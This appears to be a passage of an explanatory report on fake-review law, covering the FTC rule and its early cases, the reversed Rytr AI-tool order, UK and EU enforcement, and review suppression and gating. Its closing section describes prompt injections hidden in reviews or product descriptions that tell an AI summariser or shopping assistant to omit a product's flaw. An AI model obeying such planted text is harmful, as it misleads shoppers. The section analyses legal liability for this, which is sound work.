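The FTC could already sue over fake reviews under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Its Consumer Review Rule, in force since 21 October 2024, also lets it go straight to federal court over a breach and seek civil penalties (National Law Review, *Seeing Stars*, 2026). The maximum is $53,088 per violation.

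Under the rule, a review is fake if the reviewer doesn't exist, never used the product or materially misrepresents the experience, whether a person or a program wrote the text.

The rule also bans rewards that depend on the opinion expressed. The kettle's seller may offer $5 off the next order for a review, but not for a five-star review, even if the customer loves the kettle. British law instead requires a clear label on any review the seller paid for.

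Suppressing criticism is the third main offence. A site can't hide reviews because they are negative while implying that it shows most or all of them. It may remove reviews that are, for example, defamatory, discriminatory or clearly false. The rule also covers undisclosed reviews by company insiders, review sites that a seller controls but presents as independent, and fake followers.

### Few cases so far

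The FTC took its first public step under the rule on 22 December 2025, 14 months after the rule took effect, when it announced warning letters to ten unnamed companies. KJK's *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026) says that consumer complaints and the companies' own submissions prompted the letters. The FTC flagged conduct that included paying employees to get five-star reviews from friends and family. Recipients had five business days to confirm a plan to comply, but the letters were not findings that anyone had broken the law.

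The FTC brought the first known case under the rule in April 2026, against TruHeight, which sells supplements that supposedly help children grow taller. The FTC alleged that the company's website carried several thousand five-star reviews written by its own employees, that it gave customers free or discounted products for five-star reviews, and that bots posted comments on its social media pages from fake profiles. TruHeight settled. The FTC's final order sets a judgment of $4 million, but the company and its two owners will pay only $750,000 because they can't afford the rest.

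In May the Department of Justice and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly advertised local repair firms that didn't exist. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*, the complaint says that the owner, employees and relatives wrote five-star reviews of the invented firms, used photographs of real people to make them convincing, and bought more reviews elsewhere. The plaintiffs are seeking civil penalties.

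Some marketing websites list five other settlements from April 2026. The National Law Review's mid-May account names only TruHeight and Premium Home Service, so the other five are doubtful.

The gap between the maximum penalty and what TruHeight will pay affects how well the law deters fake reviews. Suppose each fake review brings the kettle's seller five extra sales. The seller earns $15.60 on each sale and pays $17 for the review, so it makes about $61 per review. If every fake review counted as a violation and drew the maximum penalty, a 1 in 870 chance of getting caught would cancel that profit. But if TruHeight had 3,000 fake reviews, it is paying about $250 for each, and that sum also settles the claims about its supplements. At $250 a review, the chance of getting caught would have to be about one in four to cancel the profit.

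With a handful of cases in two years, the real chance must be far lower than that, especially for sellers abroad. Most of the Amazon sellers whom He and colleagues could trace were in China. The rule probably deters established American companies more, because they have more money to lose and can't easily start again under another name. They also face private lawsuits, and the National Law Review mentions state-law class actions in Florida, California and Illinois.

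Venable's *FTC Signals Heightened Enforcement of New Consumer Review Rule* (2025) warns that the FTC will hold companies responsible for fake reviews and review suppression by their marketing agencies, regardless of their contract terms.

### Is the maker of a review-writing tool liable?

Rytr sells a subscription writing service that uses a language model, and one of its tools generated reviews and testimonials. In September 2024 the FTC published a complaint against the company under Section 5. In December it approved a settlement that banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews, without any admission by the company. The FTC cancelled the settlement a year later, on the same day as the warning letters.

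In its 2024 complaint, the FTC argued that Rytr gave its customers the means to deceive others, and that offering the tool was unfair in itself. The tool produced detailed, genuine-sounding reviews from very little input, so it presumably invented most of the details. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* reports that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, in some cases within a month. Even 10,000 in a month is about one every four minutes, day and night. The FTC concluded that the tool's "likely only use" was to produce fake reviews.

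Two of the commissioners dissented. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, now chairs the agency, and the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopts their reasoning. It sets out three situations in which the law has held a supplier responsible for a customer's deception:

- The supplier made the deceptive material itself. The complaint said only that Rytr's customers might have done so.
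- The product is inherently deceptive. The complaint itself accepted that the tool could write a first draft for an honest reviewer to edit.
- The supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use the product to deceive. The complaint showed that some users generated a great many reviews, but not that Rytr knew of any fraud, or that anyone had published a single one of them.

The unfairness claim failed for a similar reason. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. The complaint contained no evidence of injury. Ferguson added in his dissent that under the FTC's theory, makers of pencils, typewriters and billboards would be equally liable.

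The best argument for Rytr is that the FTC hadn't traced any of the drafts to a shopping site, although their number was suspicious. The comparison with pencils is weaker, because a pencil doesn't make up a customer's experience of a product. A tool that asks what the reviewer liked and disliked is easy to defend, but one that generates 500 different positive reviews from a product name has far fewer honest uses, and its maker might well have reason to know what it was for.

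No court has decided the question. The FTC also had a political reason for reopening the case, since the White House had told it, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, to review orders that burden AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the first FTC action to carry out that plan. A later Commission could bring a similar case with better evidence. For now, toolmakers have more freedom than in 2024, but a seller who posts the invented reviews is as liable as before.

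### Britain's five investigations

Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act has banned fake reviews, undisclosed paid reviews and the misleading presentation of reviews or star ratings. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can decide whether a company has broken the law without going to court, and can fine offenders up to 10% of their global turnover.

In March 2026 the CMA opened five investigations:

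| Company | What the CMA is looking into |
|---|---|
| Autotrader, a car sales site | Whether some one-star reviews were missing from its site and its star ratings |
| Feefo, which moderated those reviews | The same |
| Dignity, a funeral company | Whether it asked staff to write positive reviews of its crematoria |
| Just Eat, a food delivery platform | Whether its rating system inflated the scores of some restaurants and grocers |
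| Pasta Evangelists, a food company | Whether it offered discounts for five-star reviews without disclosing this |

None of these involves a broker or a stranger inventing praise. Most of the reviews may come from real customers, so a fake-review detector would not flag them.

All five cases were still open on 14 October (Cochrane, 2026, *Direct consumer enforcement*), and the CMA had not concluded that any of the companies had broken the law. By then it had settled seven cases under its new powers, all about online pricing, so it is too early to say how large a fine for misleading reviews will be. Based on the CMA's turnover figures, the maximum fine would be about £33 million for Dignity and £3.3 million for Pasta Evangelists. Unlike the American maximum, it doesn't depend on the number of reviews.

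Letters may have achieved more than investigations so far. The CMA checked over 100 businesses that publish reviews and wrote to 54 of them, and it says 90% of those made changes. It doesn't say how large the changes were, but sending letters is much faster than investigating each company.

### Who polices the platforms?

The EU's main rules are in the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, including amendments that took effect in May 2022. Businesses may not submit or commission false reviews to promote products. A site may not claim that its reviews come from people who bought or used the product unless it has taken reasonable and proportionate steps to check. For a widespread breach that several countries tackle together, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in those countries.

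National authorities enforce these rules and can act against platforms as well as sellers. Italy fined Trustpilot €4 million in March 2026, but the company disputes the decision.

American law puts less of a burden on sites that only host other people's reviews, but regulators can still act against a platform that misrepresents those reviews. The FTC took action against the review platform Sitejabber over ratings from customers who hadn't yet received their orders. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform with Misrepresenting Product Reviews* notes that this conduct fell outside the Consumer Review Rule, so the agency relied on the general ban on deception. The proposed order required no payment.

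Canada may go further. Its Competition Bureau is still investigating Amazon, and Osborne argues for a new federal law that would require review sites to detect fakes and punish the sellers behind them. The law would also require social networks to block searches for fake-review groups and vet advertisers more carefully. These requirements for social networks would target the places where brokers recruit, which the rules on sellers don't.

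### Hiding criticism and inviting only happy customers

A business can also mislead shoppers by using its own sentiment scores to find complaints and hide them. This is as easy as using the scores to find complaints for staff to answer.

Buying enough fake reviews to raise the kettle's displayed rating to 4.5 stars would cost about $465. On its own website, the seller could get the same result for free by hiding seven of the 40 one-star reviews.

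The FTC brought its first case over suppressing negative reviews in 2022, before the rule existed. It alleged that the online fashion retailer Fashion Nova published only four- and five-star reviews from 2015 to 2019. National Law Review's *FTC Holds Online Fashion Brand Accountable for Suppressing Negative Reviews* reports that the company agreed to pay $4.2 million.

In a more recent case, the FTC sued the fashion retailer Shein on 24 November 2026 and announced a proposed $100 million settlement. According to *Did you order from Shein?* (Richards, 2026), the agency alleges that Shein's system automatically approved four- and five-star reviews that contained certain helpful words, while lower-rated reviews with the same words went through extra screening that delayed or blocked them. Shein also allegedly suppressed reviews from customers who had returned their purchases, presumably among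 the least satisfied.

The $100 million is a poor guide to what suppressing reviews costs a company, because the case also covers late deliveries, poor customer service and claims about where Shein's cotton came from. A judge still has to sign the order, and Shein neither admits nor denies the allegations, according to Hooke's *Shopped at Shein?* (2026).

A company could make Shein's alleged mistake without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose the kettle's seller uses a program to catch abusive reviews and, to save money, runs it only on those with one or two stars. Every review removed by mistake is then a negative one. Checking all reviews by the same standard avoids this, although the company should also test whether the program mistakes angry but legitimate complaints for abuse.

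Selective invitation, often called review gating, is harder to detect because the site publishes every review it receives. A company might run a sentiment classifier on survey answers or support emails and ask only the happy customers to post a review. In the earlier example, unhappy buyers wrote 40 of the kettle's reviews and other buyers wrote 360. If invitations doubled the other buyers' reviews to 720, all 760 reviews would be honest, but the negative share would fall from 10% to 5.3% and the average would rise to 4.37, which the site would display as 4.5.

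The 5.3% negative share matches the true share of unhappy buyers in this example only by coincidence, though the seller could cite the match in its defense. Unhappy buyers were twice as likely as the others to write without being asked, and the invitations happened to double the number of reviews from the others. If the invitations had tripled that number, the negative share would have been 3.6%. A shopper comparing the kettle with a rival's also can't tell that only one of the two sellers chose whom to ask.

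The American rule may not cover this. Its ban on suppression concerns reviews that customers submitted and the site didn't display, and the unhappy buyers here were never stopped from submitting one. But KJK lists "gating mechanisms" among the prohibited ways of hiding negative feedback, so a cautious company would assume that the rule applies. Section 5, the general law, may also apply. Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, which explain how the agency applies that section, it may be unfair or deceptive for a marketer to ask all its customers for feedback and invite only the pleased ones to post reviews, if this makes the reviews substantially more positive.

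The EU directive bans misrepresenting reviews, for example by publishing only the positive ones. British law bans star ratings that give an inaccurate picture, which could also cover selectively inviting buyers to leave reviews. A company that wants more reviews can avoid that problem by inviting every buyer or a random sample. Neither law bans using sentiment scores to decide which complaints staff should answer first.

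### Do any rules cover instructions aimed at AI?

None of these review laws specifically mentions text written to manipulate a language model. Whether they cover a prompt injection depends mostly on who posted it and where.

If the kettle's seller pays a stranger to post a review containing an instruction to leave out the leaking lid, the review is illegal because it is fake, with or without the instruction. A review by a rival's employee posing as a customer is illegal for the same reason. But if a real buyer describes the kettle honestly and adds an instruction as a joke, the ban on fake reviews doesn't seem to apply, because the review reflects a genuine experience.

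A seller could also put the instruction in its own product description, which isn't a review. The general bans on deceptive practices might still apply, since a distorted recommendation misleads the shopper even if the seller wrote the text for a machine. That argument seems sound, but the deception would probably be harder to prove than an ordinary false claim. The regulator would have to show that the instruction changed what shoppers saw, and the same text can raise a product's ranking with one model and lower it with another.

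A site that removes a review because it contains an injection should be safe from a charge of suppression, as long as it treats praise and complaints alike. The law is less clear about AI summaries. If a summary doesn't mention the lid but all 40 complaints about it remain visible below the summary, the site hasn't hidden any reviews, though the summary may still mislead people who read nothing else.

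The company that runs the AI system may be responsible for the result. Cochrane, who heads consumer protection at the CMA, says that businesses using AI must be accountable to consumers and that new technology doesn't change their duties. The CMA has also published guidance on how existing consumer law applies to AI agents. A shop might therefore be responsible if a planted instruction makes its assistant recommend a leaking kettle, even if nobody finds out who wrote the instruction.
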